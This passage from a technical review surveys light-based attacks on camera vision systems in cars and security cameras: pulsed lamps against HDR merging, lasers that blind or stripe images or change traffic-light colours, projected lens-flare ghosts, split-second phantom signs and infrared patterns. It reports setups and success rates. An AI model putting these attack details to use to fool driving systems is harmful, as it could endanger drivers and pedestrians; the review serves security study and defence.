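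Dim rooms are therefore less favourable to the attack than Sayles and colleagues suggest. They expect attackers to use it in low light or controlled indoor lighting, for instance by taking over a smart bulb to deceive a home camera. At 600 lux, which is brighter than many homes, the webcam used in SLAP set its exposure to 9 milliseconds, more than twice the length at which the mug attack stopped working. The indoor successes relied on short exposures that an automatic camera might rarely set.

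Roads are a more plausible setting. Guo and colleagues argue that driving cameras usually need exposures shorter than 1/500 of a second to avoid motion blur. Their attack worked on a partly cloudy day, though they do not report how much light fell on the sign. In the scale model, the attack became less successful as they increased the ambient light, and they suggest that an attacker might have to avoid signs in direct sun.

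Camera makers also have a reason to use longer exposures, because many traffic lights and car lamps contain flickering LEDs, and a very short exposure can catch them while they are off. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) note that using longer exposures and combining several exposures can reduce this problem. Longer exposures would also blur an attacker's stripes, but combining exposures creates a different weakness.

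### Cameras that combine several exposures

Many phones, security cameras and vehicle cameras take a quick series of short and long exposures and merge them, so that both bright and dark areas show detail. This technique, temporal high dynamic range (HDR), works well only if the lighting stays the same throughout the series. In September 2026, Domeke and colleagues introduced FLASH, an attack that points a pulsed lamp at the camera. The pulses add more light to some exposures than to others, so the software merges pictures that do not match.

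FLASH needs no exact synchronisation and no knowledge of the model that analyses the picture. The added light can make the final image darker. Compared with continuous light, FLASH caused extreme darkening in 50.0% of frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and 33.7% from a Wyze security camera. The Wyze camera switched to its low-visibility response in all ten trials with FLASH but in none with continuous light or flashes at random frequencies, so the timing of the pulses mattered as well as the glare.

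The researchers also tested a stationary car camera running openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The area around a traffic cone became severely dark in 23.0% of frames, and the display stopped showing the planned path. The attack degrades the image but does not target a particular label, so it is closer to blinding a camera than to the mug or stop-sign attacks. In simulations, the effect was strongest at short range and in low ambient light, where long exposures weaken stripe attacks.

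## Laser light sent into the camera

A laser can reach a camera's lens from much farther away than the lamp in FLASH can. In 2022, Yan and colleagues used a laser at the roadside, 40 to 80 metres from a moving car, to make software read a red traffic light as green in 16 of 38 trials. Light aimed at a lens can have three effects. It can saturate the sensor, turning part or all of the picture white. If the light pulses, a rolling shutter records it as coloured stripes. The light can also reflect between the pieces of glass in the lens and form faint extra images called ghosts, which can carry a projected pattern.

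### What a narrow beam gains

A lit sign scatters light in all directions, and only a tiny fraction of it enters the camera. Light sent directly into the lens avoids that loss.

A laser also stays concentrated over long distances. In the roadside tests, its spot was about 15 centimetres wide at 40 metres. If the light is spread evenly, each lumen in a spot of that size gives about 57 lux, compared with about 0.36 lux for SLAP's projector at 2 metres. The laser therefore gives about 150 times as many lux per lumen at 20 times the distance. Light from an ordinary lamp weakens much faster with distance. When Domeke and colleagues moved their pulsed flashlight from 2 to 8 metres away from an iPhone 16 Pro, its effect on the video's brightness fell by about four-fifths.

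Clean air scatters very little light sideways, so a bystander next to the beam sees almost nothing, though fog or dust would reveal the beam. People in the target car are more likely to notice it, because a 15-centimetre spot is far wider than a camera lens and the rest of the light lands on the surrounding windscreen.

Dust, scratches and internal reflections in a real lens spread some of the beam's light across the sensor, whereas a perfect lens would focus it all to a single point. A laser can therefore tint areas of the picture far from its own position.

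### Saturation

A photodiode can hold only a limited amount of charge. Once it is full, its pixel records the maximum value no matter how much more light arrives. To prevent this, cameras shorten the exposure time and reduce the gain, the electronic amplification of the signal. Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues explain in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (2015) that blinding begins when the camera cannot reduce either any further. They tested a Mobileye C2-270, a driver-assistance camera, at distances of up to 2 metres. A red laser hid part of a checkerboard behind it.

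Even a laser of one colour can turn a picture white, because each colour filter on the sensor lets through a little light of the other colours. At high enough intensity, this leaked light saturates the other colour channels too.

The multi-exposure cameras that FLASH targets cope better with a steady beam. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a test with a laser directly below a real stop sign, 10 metres from the camera. The detector missed the sign with a single exposure, but with HDR switched on it found the sign with a score of 0.99, almost the same as without the laser. The detector also labelled a building as a train in both laser images, so HDR did not undo all the damage. The test compared only individual images.

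### Stripes that hide objects

Köhler and colleagues aimed a pulsed laser at eight cameras, each facing a printed picture of a busy junction. The laser left stripes in the images from all seven rolling-shutter cameras, which ranged from a cheap home camera to a phone, but not in those from the one global-shutter camera.

The researchers then measured the effect on object detectors, partly by simulation. They recorded real laser stripes with a surveillance camera in near-darkness and added them to frames from 50 driving videos and 25 surveillance videos, producing about 7 million altered frames. They tested two detectors, SSD (2016) and Faster R-CNN (2015), and counted an object as hidden if the detector had found it in the original frame but drew no sufficiently similar box in the altered one.

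Many narrow stripes hid more objects than a few wide ones with the same total area. At an exposure time of 0.2 milliseconds, which the camera set on a cloudy day, narrow stripes hid 82% of objects from SSD and 51% from Faster R-CNN. With the longest pulses, the rates reached 90% and 65%, although the study's abstract gives a lower maximum of 75% for SSD. On a sunny day the camera set an exposure of 0.032 milliseconds, so the rows collected less laser light, and the stripes hid fewer objects.

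The stripes land in random places, so an attacker cannot use them to target a particular pedestrian or car. The simulation also left out any reaction by the camera, although a real camera might change its exposure or focus when the laser hits it.

Köhler and colleagues call the stripes stealthier than blinding, meaning harder to detect for an automatic monitor that compares each frame with the one before. With the alarm threshold set high enough to avoid all false alarms, one such monitor detected every blinding attack but only 6.55% of the stripe attacks. The 6.55% figure comes from the shortest exposure, while the 90% rate for hidden objects comes from the longest, so the study does not show that the same attack can hide 90% of objects and also escape the monitor that often.

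### Changing the colour of a traffic light

Yan and colleagues tried to cause a more specific error, in which the detector reads a traffic light as the wrong colour. They used a red laser to try to turn green into red, and a green laser for the reverse. The attack worked best when the laser's stripe in the image covered the whole traffic light. If the stripe's edge cut across the housing, the detector often failed to detect the traffic light, and a very wide stripe also lowered the detector's confidence.

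They attacked two recognition systems, the one in Apollo and a network written for a competition run by the dashcam company Nexar. In simulation, they added stripes to 240 street photographs and chose the best laser settings for each traffic light. Apollo then read 45 of 248 red lights as green (18%) and 86 of 250 green lights as red (34%). With one setting for all photographs, the highest rates were 14.5% and 26.8%.

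The next test used real lasers, a real traffic light and five stationary cameras. The traffic light stood 5 to 15 metres away in various positions. Its lamps had half the usual diameter, so the researchers treat these distances as equivalent to 10 to 30 metres from a full-size light. The table gives the share of trials in which the system read the target colour.

| Camera | Apollo: red to green | Apollo: green to red | Nexar network: red to green | Nexar network: green to red |
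|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR0132AT (sensor believed to be used by Tesla) | 31.7% | 73.3% | 28.3% | 99.2% |
| Xiaomi dashcam | 32.5% | 17.2% | 14.8% | 64.0% |
| Hikvision dashcam | 15.4% | 39.1% | 1.2% | 21.3% |
| OPPO K3 phone | 4.4% | 32.2% | 59.6% | 45.2% |
| OpenMV H7 | 17.4% | 47.4% | 0% | 100% |

The success rates usually quoted from this study are the averages for the first camera: 30% for red to green and 86.25% for green to red. Across all cameras and both systems, the red-to-green rate averages 20.5%. The green-to-red rates in the study's table average 53.9%, although its text gives 44.95%.

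Under the green laser, Apollo and the Nexar network failed to detect the traffic light more often than they misidentified its colour. Apollo missed the light in 32.7% of these trials and the Nexar network missed it in 48.0%.

The results also depended on preparation. In a separate comparison, settings from the researchers' simulation turned green into red in 14 of 20 attempts, while settings picked by an uninformed volunteer worked in 6 of 20. An attacker would need a similar camera and photographs of the particular traffic light to prepare in the same way.

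### From more than 40 metres away

The researchers ran the moving-car tests in two stages. First, they put the laser inside the car, which removed the problem of aiming. They drove at 5 to 20 kilometres per hour, and Apollo read the wrong colour over consecutive frames in 23 of 27 trials. In the best trials, the error lasted more than one second.

A researcher then aimed a stronger laser by hand from the roadside, 40 to 80 metres from the car. The attack turned red into green in 16 of 38 trials (42%) and green into red in 9 of 50 (18%). Yan and colleagues attribute the lower overall success rate to unsteady aim. They do not explain why red to green now succeeded more often than green to red, the reverse of the stationary result.

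According to the study's abstract, the attack works in continuous frames from more than 40 metres away. The roadside trials support the distance, but the study gives the duration of the errors only for the laser inside the car, so it is unclear how long a roadside attacker could maintain the wrong colour.

### Ghosts that carry a picture

*Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles* (Yan, Xu and Liu, 2016) described making a camera report false objects by interfering with its sensor as extremely difficult. *GhostImage* (Man, Li and Gerdes, 2020) showed a way to do it with a projector.

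An attacker can point a projector at a camera and use lens flare to make a pattern appear over a stop sign in the camera's image. Without flare, the projector would have to stand in front of the sign and block it. Flare occurs when a small part of any bright light reflects back and forth between the lens's glass surfaces before reaching the sensor, forming ghosts away from the image of the light source itself. An ordinary lamp's ghosts are plain patches of colour, but Man and colleagues discovered that a projector's ghosts contain part of the projected picture, so the projector can stand off to one side of the sign.

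Automatic exposure helps the attacker. Man and colleagues found that the real scene dims by a factor of

$$\gamma = \frac{I_{env}}{I + I_{env}}$$

where $I_{env}$ is the ambient light and $I$ is the projector's light at the camera, both in lux. With 300 lux of ambient light and 400 from the projector, $\gamma$ is 0.43, so the real sign appears less than half as bright as before. The shorter exposure dims the ghost too, but a stronger projector still makes it brighter overall.

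The main limit is detail, because a ghost shows only a tiny part of the beam and the beam widens with distance. The pattern could have 32 by 32 cells at 1 metre but only 2 by 2 at 5 metres. The researchers tested a small classifier that knew eight US road signs, and first projected simple shrunken pictures of the target sign. These made the classifier mistake a real sign for the target in 33% of trials at 1 metre, 10% at 4 metres and none at 5 metres.

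Patterns computed with full access to the classifier worked much better. At 1 metre, they could make it see a sign that was not there in every trial. Outdoors, with the projector about 4 metres from a camera on a car's bonnet, the rates for changing one sign into another were:

| Time | Ambient light (lux) | Targeted success, all signs | Stop sign read as "yield" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 40,000 | 0% | 0% |
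| Dusk | 4,000 | 51% | 100% |
| Night | 30 | 42.9% | 100% |

The result at 4,000 lux shows the advantage of sending light into the lens, because SLAP, which lit the sign itself, had lost most of its effect on three of four networks at 600 lux. The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different networks and distances. At noon, the laser light was too weak even when it was sent directly into the lens.

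The attack also worked on other cameras. When the researchers reused their optical model on a second vehicle camera without adjusting it, the success rate for creating a false sign fell to 75% at 1 metre and 12.5% at 4 metres. On a Ring home security camera at 1 metre, untargeted patterns misled Inception v3 (2015) every time, but the test covered only six pictures on a monitor.

These rates are for classifiers given an image already cropped to the ghost. In a working system, a detector would first have to find that area. Man and colleagues show one example of the detector YOLOv3 (2018) finding a projected stop sign, but they give no success rate for detectors.

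### Line of sight, tracking and timing

All these attacks need an unobstructed path to the lens, so a passing lorry can interrupt them. In the stationary tests by Yan and colleagues, most successes came when the laser was within 45 degrees of the direction the camera pointed, because the stripe became too faint at wider angles.

Tracking is hardest when the car moves across the beam. A camera moving sideways at 20 kilometres per hour would cross a 15-centimetre spot in about 0.03 seconds, roughly the duration of one video frame. A car driving towards the laser is easier to follow, although bumps still shake the camera. In the roadside trials, the researcher kept light on the camera in 77 of 88 attempts, but the attack changed the colour in only 25.

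Timing was another difficulty, because the attacker does not know when each frame begins, as in the untargeted version of GhostStripe. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), a study of printed patches near traffic lights, lists synchronisation and tracking as requirements of the laser attack. Yan and colleagues suggest letting the stripe drift slowly down the picture so that it covers the traffic light for a few seconds. The attacker must still know the camera's frame rate, which ranged from 20 to about 45 frames per second among the four cameras for which the researchers list a rate.

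GhostImage uses steady light, so it needs no timing, but it requires more precise aiming. The ghost has to cover the sign almost completely, and it shifts whenever the camera moves relative to the projector. The random stripes used by Köhler and colleagues avoid both the timing and aiming problems, but the attacker cannot control what they hide.

### Tests with complete driving systems

Most of the success rates above come from images fed to a detector or classifier. Köhler and colleagues also tested Pylot, a complete self-driving program, in the CARLA simulator. They added recorded laser stripes to the images from Pylot's wide-angle camera while a pedestrian or cyclist crossed in front of the car.

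| Road user | Detector | Collisions without attack | Collisions under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | SSD | 5% | 67% |
| Pedestrian | Faster R-CNN | 5% | 47% |
| Cyclist | SSD | 15% | 65% |
| Cyclist | Faster R-CNN | 0% | 97% |

In the video test, the stripes hid fewer objects from Faster R-CNN than from SSD, yet the car with Faster R-CNN hit the cyclist more often, so the share of hidden objects is a poor guide to how often a car will crash. Pylot used its laser scanner only to work out the car's position, so no other sensor could reveal the missing pedestrian. The number of runs is uncertain, because the study reports 50 per scenario without an attack and 50 runs cannot produce a rate of 5% or 15%.

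Yan and colleagues tested Apollo's driving behaviour less directly, by making a virtual traffic light display the sequences of wrong colours from their most successful trials. Apollo began to brake or move off within half a second, and in some runs it drove through a red light or stopped in the middle of the junction. This test shows how Apollo responds to a wrong colour, but not how often a laser would cause one.

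Recent tests on real vehicles are limited. The car running openpilot in the FLASH study stayed parked, with the lamp only 3 metres in front of it, and Domeke and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a failure of object detection, planning or control. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a laser attack on the depth camera of a QCar, a small research vehicle, while it was driving itself. The aim was to disrupt obstacle detection and braking and to collect data for an intrusion detector. A small test vehicle with one blinded camera differs greatly from a road car with several kinds of sensor.

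### Danger to eyes and sensors

The roadside laser was a Class 4 device, the most hazardous class, for which people must avoid even scattered light. Yan and colleagues warn that looking into the beam for a long time could damage passengers' eyes. They roughly calculate that exposure at 20 metres is about four times that at 40 metres, so the danger grows as the car approaches. They ran the trials in a closed area under safety rules. On a public road, an attack meant only to mislead the software could also dazzle or injure the driver.

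The laser could also damage the camera, because the lens concentrates the beam on a small part of the sensor. Yan, Xu and Liu warn that attacks on vehicle sensors can cause physical damage, and a summary of their study by KAIST, a South Korean university, says that strong light could damage automotive cameras. Neither *They See Me Rollin'* nor *Rolling Colors* reports whether its lasers damaged any pixels. Permanently damaged pixels would show up in every later picture, leaving evidence of the attack.

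## Switching the light on only when a target is near

Unlike a sticker, a light can affect one chosen vehicle and leave the object unchanged afterwards. *ITPATCH* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how an attacker could attack only at certain hours or only while a chosen vehicle approaches. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers the last 50 metres before a sign in 3.6 seconds. If the light is on only for that time, drivers who come earlier or later see a normal sign.

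Much shorter displays have fooled commercial driver-assistance systems. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) made a Tesla stop in the middle of a road by showing it a stop sign for half a second. Displays this short work far better for adding a false object than for hiding a real one.

### What switching off hides

People who inspect the object later, or drive past while the light is off, see nothing unusual, and a driver who glances away may miss a short display. But anyone looking at the object while the light is on can see the pattern, unless the attacker uses infrared or a flicker too fast for the eye to detect.

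On their project's web page, Nassi and colleagues list the lack of evidence at the scene as an advantage over stickers. But the attack works only if the target's camera captures the pattern, so any video that the car or a dashcam stores will contain it.

The equipment is also hard to hide. Yuan and colleagues argue that people can easily trace a laser or projector beam to its source, although their own attack needs an ultraviolet lamp by the roadside or in a nearby car. Nassi and colleagues suggest flying the projector on a drone or hacking an internet-connected billboard, so the attacker never has to visit the scene.

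A well-timed attack is not necessarily short. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), a projector started casting false lane lines onto a test track five seconds into the run and stayed on for the whole eight-second attack window. Bystanders could see the lines as well as the camera could.

### Split-second phantoms

Nassi and colleagues define a "phantom" as a flat image, projected or shown on a screen, that a driver-assistance system treats as a real object. Most attacks described so far need a calculated pattern, but a phantom is just a picture of a stop sign or a pedestrian. The detector recognises the picture correctly, and its only error is to treat it as a solid object.

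The researchers tested the Mobileye 630, an add-on camera that warns the driver but does not control the car, and the Tesla Model X with two generations of its computer hardware. In one test, they projected an image of a pedestrian onto a closed road, and the Tesla, on cruise control, braked from 18 miles per hour to 14. Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot* reports a stronger result, in which the car stopped for an image of a pedestrian that appeared for a fraction of a second.

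To find the shortest display that the Tesla would detect, the researchers showed it stop signs on a screen two metres away, for between one and 24 frames of a 24-frame-per-second video. The car detected every sign shown for longer than 416 milliseconds, a total of 105 displays if they played each video once.

In *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) describe a later test in a more realistic setting. They put a 42-inch television on a closed campus road to stand in for a billboard, and inserted a stop sign into one corner of a McDonald's advertisement for 500 milliseconds. Tesla's Autopilot stopped the car. The car's depth sensors could not have confirmed a solid object, and the researchers suspect that Autopilot follows a "better safe than sorry" policy and relies on the camera when the sensors disagree.

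The Mobileye needed less time. In *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues found that projecting a road sign for 100 milliseconds was enough and that shorter displays failed, probably because of the camera's frame rate. They made 20 drives for each hour of the day, and the attack worked at all hours, but best in the evening and at night. In a separate demonstration, a drone projected a speed limit sign onto a building, and the Mobileye displayed a limit of 90 kilometres per hour on a road where the limit was 30.

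Published display times vary. The project's web page lists 125 milliseconds for the Tesla billboard test, but Kaspersky, a security company, attributes that figure to the Mobileye and gives about 400 milliseconds for the Tesla, which fits the screen test better. The study's abstract has "a few milliseconds", far less than any of these times.

Half a second is long enough for an attentive person to notice a stop sign. The researchers therefore also wrote an algorithm that finds the parts of an advertisement where viewers are least likely to look, according to Americans for Ben-Gurion University's *Phantom Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*.

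### Why hiding an object takes longer

Driving software usually combines evidence from many frames, partly to filter out chance errors. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) studied trackers, which link detections from successive frames into the path of one object. With commonly recommended settings and 30 frames per second, a tracker accepts a new object after six consecutive detections, or 0.2 seconds. It drops an existing object only after 60 frames without a detection, or 2 seconds. A car moving at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 3 metres in 0.2 seconds and 28 metres in 2 seconds.

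Commercial sign recognition can be even harder to fool in this way. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from leading US brands and concluded that commercial systems commonly remember a detected sign until the car has passed it. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed whenever the system might detect it, whereas a false sign needs to be detected only once.

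A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ at each of $n$ independent moments, then

$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^{\,n}, \qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1-(1-p)^{n}$$

With 20 moments, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each moment keeps it hidden throughout in only 12% of approaches. An attack that creates a false sign 10% of the time at each moment succeeds in 88%. In practice, neighbouring frames look alike, so an attack tends to succeed or fail on them together, and the real gap is smaller but still large. When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, some printed attacks with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time.

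A false sign could also stay in the system's memory after the light is switched off, because the system removes a sign only after the car has passed its apparent position. Wang and colleagues used printed patches in their road tests, so they did not test this with a projection.

An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore keep the light on for most of the approach. In the outdoor test of SLAP, the car took roughly 3 to 4 seconds to drive from 18 metres to 7 metres from the sign, and the projected pattern was in plain view the whole time. To defend against phantoms, designers can require the software to detect an object in more frames before accepting it, but the car then reacts later to real objects.

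Jia and colleagues found a faster way to mislead a tracker. Their attack removes the detector's box around an object and creates another slightly to one side. The tracker registers the shift as movement and follows a path that leads away from the real object. This took two or three frames on average. With three frames, the attack succeeded nearly every time, whereas simply hiding the object succeeded in at most 25% of cases. They tested the attack with patches in 20 recorded video clips. A light-based version would have to shift the box just as precisely within about a tenth of a second.

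### L-HAWK: a patch that a laser activates

Some attacks use light only as a switch and put the detailed pattern on a printed patch. Liu, Liu and colleagues presented one such design, *L-HAWK*, at the NDSS security conference in 2025. The patch by itself is meant to have no effect on ordinary traffic. When a pulsed laser hits the target car's camera, the rolling shutter records a coloured stripe across the picture, and the patch and stripe together cause the vision system to make an error.

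An earlier attack, TPatch (2023), used sound to disturb the camera's image stabiliser and so blur the picture. Its average success rate was 59% at 7 metres. A laser reaches much further, but its stripe varies with distance, angle and ambient light. Liu and colleagues therefore optimise the patch $\delta$ and the stripe $t$ together. Without the terms that make the patch printable and natural-looking, the objective is

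$$\min_{\delta,\,t}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\eta}\big[\alpha\,\ell_{\text{attack}}(x,\delta,t+\eta) + \beta\,\ell_{\text{benign}}(x,\delta)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a road scene and $\eta$ is the noise that the laser adds as it scatters inside the lens. The first term is small when the model makes the desired error with the stripe present, and the second is small when the model is correct without the stripe. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two terms. The program improves the patch for a range of stripes, then searches for the stripe that works best with the new patch, and repeats.

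The noise mattered most. Yan and colleagues had simulated it as normally distributed in their traffic-light attack, but real scattering looks quite different and changes with the laser's angle. Liu and colleagues measured the noise by comparing camera frames with and without the laser. In a digital test, TPatch's method of computing patches had an average success rate of 15.2%. Optimising the patch and stripe together raised this to 41.8%, and adding the measured noise raised it to 94.4%. An attempt counted as a success only if the patch was also harmless without the stripe.

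These averages cover four kinds of attack: hiding an object, creating one, changing a detector's label and changing a classifier's label. They match the study's results for just two networks, YOLOv5 (2020) and ResNet-50 (2015). The test stripes probably contained the same kind of noise as the training stripes, which would favour the method trained on it. Tests with real lasers are therefore a better guide.

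### L-HAWK on the road

With a stationary car and the laser 30 metres away, Liu and colleagues report average success rates of 99.8% for hiding an object, 88.4% for creating one and 90.3% for changing a label. But these figures include videos with the laser off, where success means the patch had no effect. With the laser on, the study's results average 99.6%, 79.0% and 84.4%. Success also depended heavily on the camera. With an iPhone XR, the attack made YOLOv3 (2018) detect a false object in only 23.3% of frames.

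The best-known figure, 91.9% at 50 metres, comes from a test with a car moving at 5 kilometres per hour in about 511 lux. The laser was 50 metres from the car, but the patch, 60 centimetres square, was never more than 15 metres from the camera. The figure also excludes label changes and covers only the best 50 consecutive frames of about 300. The table shows the results for the best 150 frames. Each figure is an average over three detectors, with a separate patch made for each.

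| Attack | Best 50 frames | Best 150 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding an object | 100% | 98.0% |
| Creating an object | 83.3% | 44.4% |
| Changing a label | 68.7% | 34.4% |

L-HAWK hid signs much more consistently than it created them, which suits attacks on systems that remember what they have seen. Hiding worked better partly because the green stripe itself disrupts the red of a stop sign. The stripe alone was probably not enough, though, because in the digital test the same kind of stripe with TPatch's patches hid objects in only 10.7% of cases.

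The attack succeeded less often as the car went faster. Across all usable frames, the success rate for hiding a sign fell from 100% at 10 kilometres per hour to 84% at 50, and the rate for creating one fell from 85.3% to 52%. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of aiming the laser. At 20 kilometres per hour, the attack reportedly hid the sign in every frame, but in a separate aiming test at that speed they kept the laser on the camera only 65.3% of the time. Either the conditions in the two tests differed, or the patch sometimes hid the sign without the laser.

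### Does a hybrid escape the trade-off?

L-HAWK's patch is much harder for software to detect than an ordinary one while the laser is off. Three adversarial-patch detectors flagged it in 2.5% to 4.7% of cases without the laser, but in 99% to 100% with it. The attack also worked in brighter light than SLAP's projector could handle, though direct sunlight is many times brighter than any level tested. Across tests at 119, 758 and 2,237 lux, it hid signs in an average of 98.7% of frames but created false ones in only 62.1%.

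In return, the attacker gives up the main benefit of using only light, because a large printed square stays at the roadside for anyone to find. The attacker still faces the aiming and timing problems of earlier laser attacks on cameras. Liu and colleagues concede that the laser is easier to notice at close range and in dim surroundings.

Other hybrids shine light on the patch without interfering with the camera. *SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a printed patch that hides a stop sign under one colour of light and changes its label under another. The print supplies the detail, so an attacker needs only a coloured lamp to trigger it. In physical tests on three detectors, the patch hid the sign in 96.1% to 98.9% of cases and changed its label in 58.8% to 69.2%. Without coloured light, the patch is meant to be harmless, but it was so in only 83.8% to 93.7% of cases. It also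 worked less well in daylight, where the coloured light fades as a projector's does.

Yuan and colleagues replaced the visible print with fluorescent ink, which is transparent until an ultraviolet lamp makes it glow. In low light, they report success rates of at least 98.31% for creating a false sign or changing a label, and at least 87.81% for hiding a sign. A passer-by would not notice the ink in ordinary light, but the attacker has to apply it to the sign beforehand, and an inspector with an ultraviolet lamp could find it. People can also see the glow while the lamp is on. An infrared display can likewise be harmless when off, and people cannot see its light even when it is on.

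## Infrared light

People cannot see near-infrared light, but many cameras record it, so an infrared pattern can stay on a road sign without drivers or pedestrians seeing it. In a study from September 2025, a patterned infrared lamp made a classifier mistake signs for specific other signs in 85% to 99% of frames filmed from a moving car. In June 2026, a spinning infrared display made one classifier misread a stop sign in every frame at distances from 5 to 20 metres, although most other models still read the sign correctly at 5 metres. These attacks work only on cameras without an infrared filter, and they weaken or fail in strong daylight.

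### Why infrared light looks magenta to a camera

The human eye responds to wavelengths up to about 760 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Typical camera sensors also respond to near-infrared light between 780 and 1,000 nanometres, according to *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026).

A camera sensor has no separate channel for infrared light. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues explain in *Invisible Reflections* (2024) that the sensor's red, green and blue filters let some infrared through, so the camera records it as a false mixture of those colours. White balance usually amplifies red and blue more than green, which shifts the mixture towards magenta.

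The tint varies with the sensor and the scene, and can be red, purple, magenta or orange. In one automotive camera, an infrared laser spot looked orange in bright surroundings and purple in dim ones.

An ordinary projector can mix almost any colour from three, but an infrared lamp produces roughly one tint in a given camera, so the attacker can choose the light's position and brightness but not its colour. This matters because some colours mislead a network much more than others. Kühr and colleagues also built a visible-light version of their display and put coloured circles in front of a stop sign. Blue, cyan and magenta circles caused an error in every frame at all distances from 5 to 20 metres, while a red circle caused none at 5 metres. Their infrared display looked magenta, so a camera that shows infrared as red might be harder to fool with the same display.

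### From the camera lens to the sign

Sato and colleagues mention a 2018 attack that used infrared lamps hidden in a hat to evade face recognition. In *I Can See the Light* (2021), Wang, Yao and colleagues aimed infrared LEDs directly at the cameras of a Tesla Model 3. The light created a false traffic signal and disrupted both the car's recognition of vehicles ahead and its camera-based positioning.

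As with a visible laser, the attacker had to keep the light on a moving camera. Wang and colleagues also proposed a defence in which software checks for a traffic light's reflection on the road, because an infrared lamp aimed at a lens doesn't produce one.

Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues avoided the tracking problem in *WIP* (2023) by shining an infrared laser on the sign. They photographed a sign with and without the laser spot, subtracted one picture from the other, and pasted the difference onto various parts of the sign in simulation. A search then found the position that most reduced the classifier's confidence in the correct label.

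In a room with 100 lux of ambient light, the real spot caused an error in all 40 photographs of a stop sign and all 40 of a speed limit sign, taken from 3 metres away. Spots in random positions caused errors in only 6.75% of the stop sign photographs and 34% of the speed limit sign photographs, so position mattered as well as the added light. Each set of 40 consisted of ten frames against each of four backgrounds, so the sample was less varied than its size suggests.

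The 2024 study also optimised the size and brightness of the spot, and used expectation over transformation to make it more robust. Indoors, the attack succeeded every time with four cameras, including a webcam and two automotive models. But the results were much weaker on red signs than on white ones:

- **Ambient light:** A spot optimised at 100 lux worked on the speed limit sign at every level tested from 50 to 300 lux. On the stop sign, success dropped sharply above 230 lux.
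- **Transfer:** Spots computed for small networks also worked on DenseNet-121 (2017) and ResNet-50 (2015) when the target was a speed limit sign, but never when it was a stop sign.
- **Distance:** A spot on the stop sign fooled the detector YOLOv3 (2018) at 6 metres, the distance for which the researchers had computed it, but not at 4, 5 or 7 metres.

Sato and colleagues attribute the first two differences to contrast, because the tinted spot stands out less against red paint than against white.

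They also filmed both signs from a car moving at 5 to 13 kilometres per hour. The classifiers misread the speed limit sign in 99% to 100% of frames and the stop sign in 80% to 100%. In the daytime drives, the laser was 1.5 metres from the sign and the light level was about 982 lux, roughly one-eighteenth of that on a sunny day. A separate test on the white speed limit sign used the study's longest range, 25 metres between laser and sign. The researchers did not test the attack in strong sunshine, where they expect it would need a laser of the most hazardous class.

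### Targeted attacks with a patterned lamp

A single laser spot can make a classifier err, but Sato and colleagues did not try to control which wrong label it gave. Zimmer and colleagues wanted to choose the label, which required a more detailed pattern. They lit the whole sign with an infrared lamp and put a transparent film with small dark squares in front of the lamp. In the camera's picture, the sign keeps its normal colours where a square blocks the infrared and takes on an infrared tint everywhere else.

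They modelled the tint with one equation for each colour channel $c$:

$$IR_c = VIS_c + \rho_c\,VIS_r$$

Here $VIS_c$ is the pixel's normal value in that channel, $VIS_r$ is its normal value in the red channel, and $IR_c$ is its value under the infrared lamp. The factor $\rho_c$ is largest for red and shrinks as ambient light increases. In this model, red and white paint brighten under the lamp, while black print hardly changes. Each small part of the sign can therefore only be tinted or untinted, whereas SLAP's projector could give each cell its own colour.

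With so few options, a simple search is enough. The program starts with randomly placed squares, moves some of them, and keeps the new arrangement if it brings the classifier closer to the desired error. It moves fewer squares as the search goes on. The attacker needs the classifier's confidence scores but not its weights.

The table shows simulated attack success rates against GTSRB-CNN, a small classifier for German signs.

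| Ambient light (lux) | Speed limit read as the lowest limit | Stop sign read as a chosen speed limit | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 76% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 73% | 95% |
| 2,000 | 92% | 69% | 94% |
| 3,000 | 81% | 57% | 89% |
| 4,000 | 41% | 15% | 68% |

Brighter surroundings reduce the success rate of targeted attacks much more than that of untargeted attacks. Getting a stop sign misclassified as a speed limit sign is the hardest targeted attack at every light level, probably because the two signs look so different.

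In physical tests at about 1,000 lux, with the lamp 2 metres from the sign, the researchers tried ten patterns for each type of attack, and all of them worked indoors. Outdoors, nine of ten made a speed limit look lower and eight of ten made one look higher. All ten worked for each of the other three aims: making a stop sign look like a speed limit sign, causing any wrong label, and hiding a sign from a detector. Signs lit with unpatterned infrared light were still classified correctly, so the errors came from the pattern.

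The attack also worked from a moving car. It made a stop sign look like a speed limit sign in 96.3% of frames at 10 kilometres per hour and in 84.5% at 30 kilometres per hour. It made a speed limit look lower in 99.4% and 98.0% of frames at the same two speeds.

These are strong targeted results for an attack that people cannot see, but the conditions were fairly favourable. The physical tests reached only 1,100 lux, so the results at 2,000 lux and above come only from simulation. An earlier, weaker lamp worked only up to 300 lux. The targeted tests also used small classifiers on images cropped to the sign. In simulation, patterns made for GTSRB-CNN caused errors in 75% of cases with ResNet-50 but only 58% with the newer ConvNeXt (2022), even though any wrong label counted as an error.

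### A display that needs a long exposure

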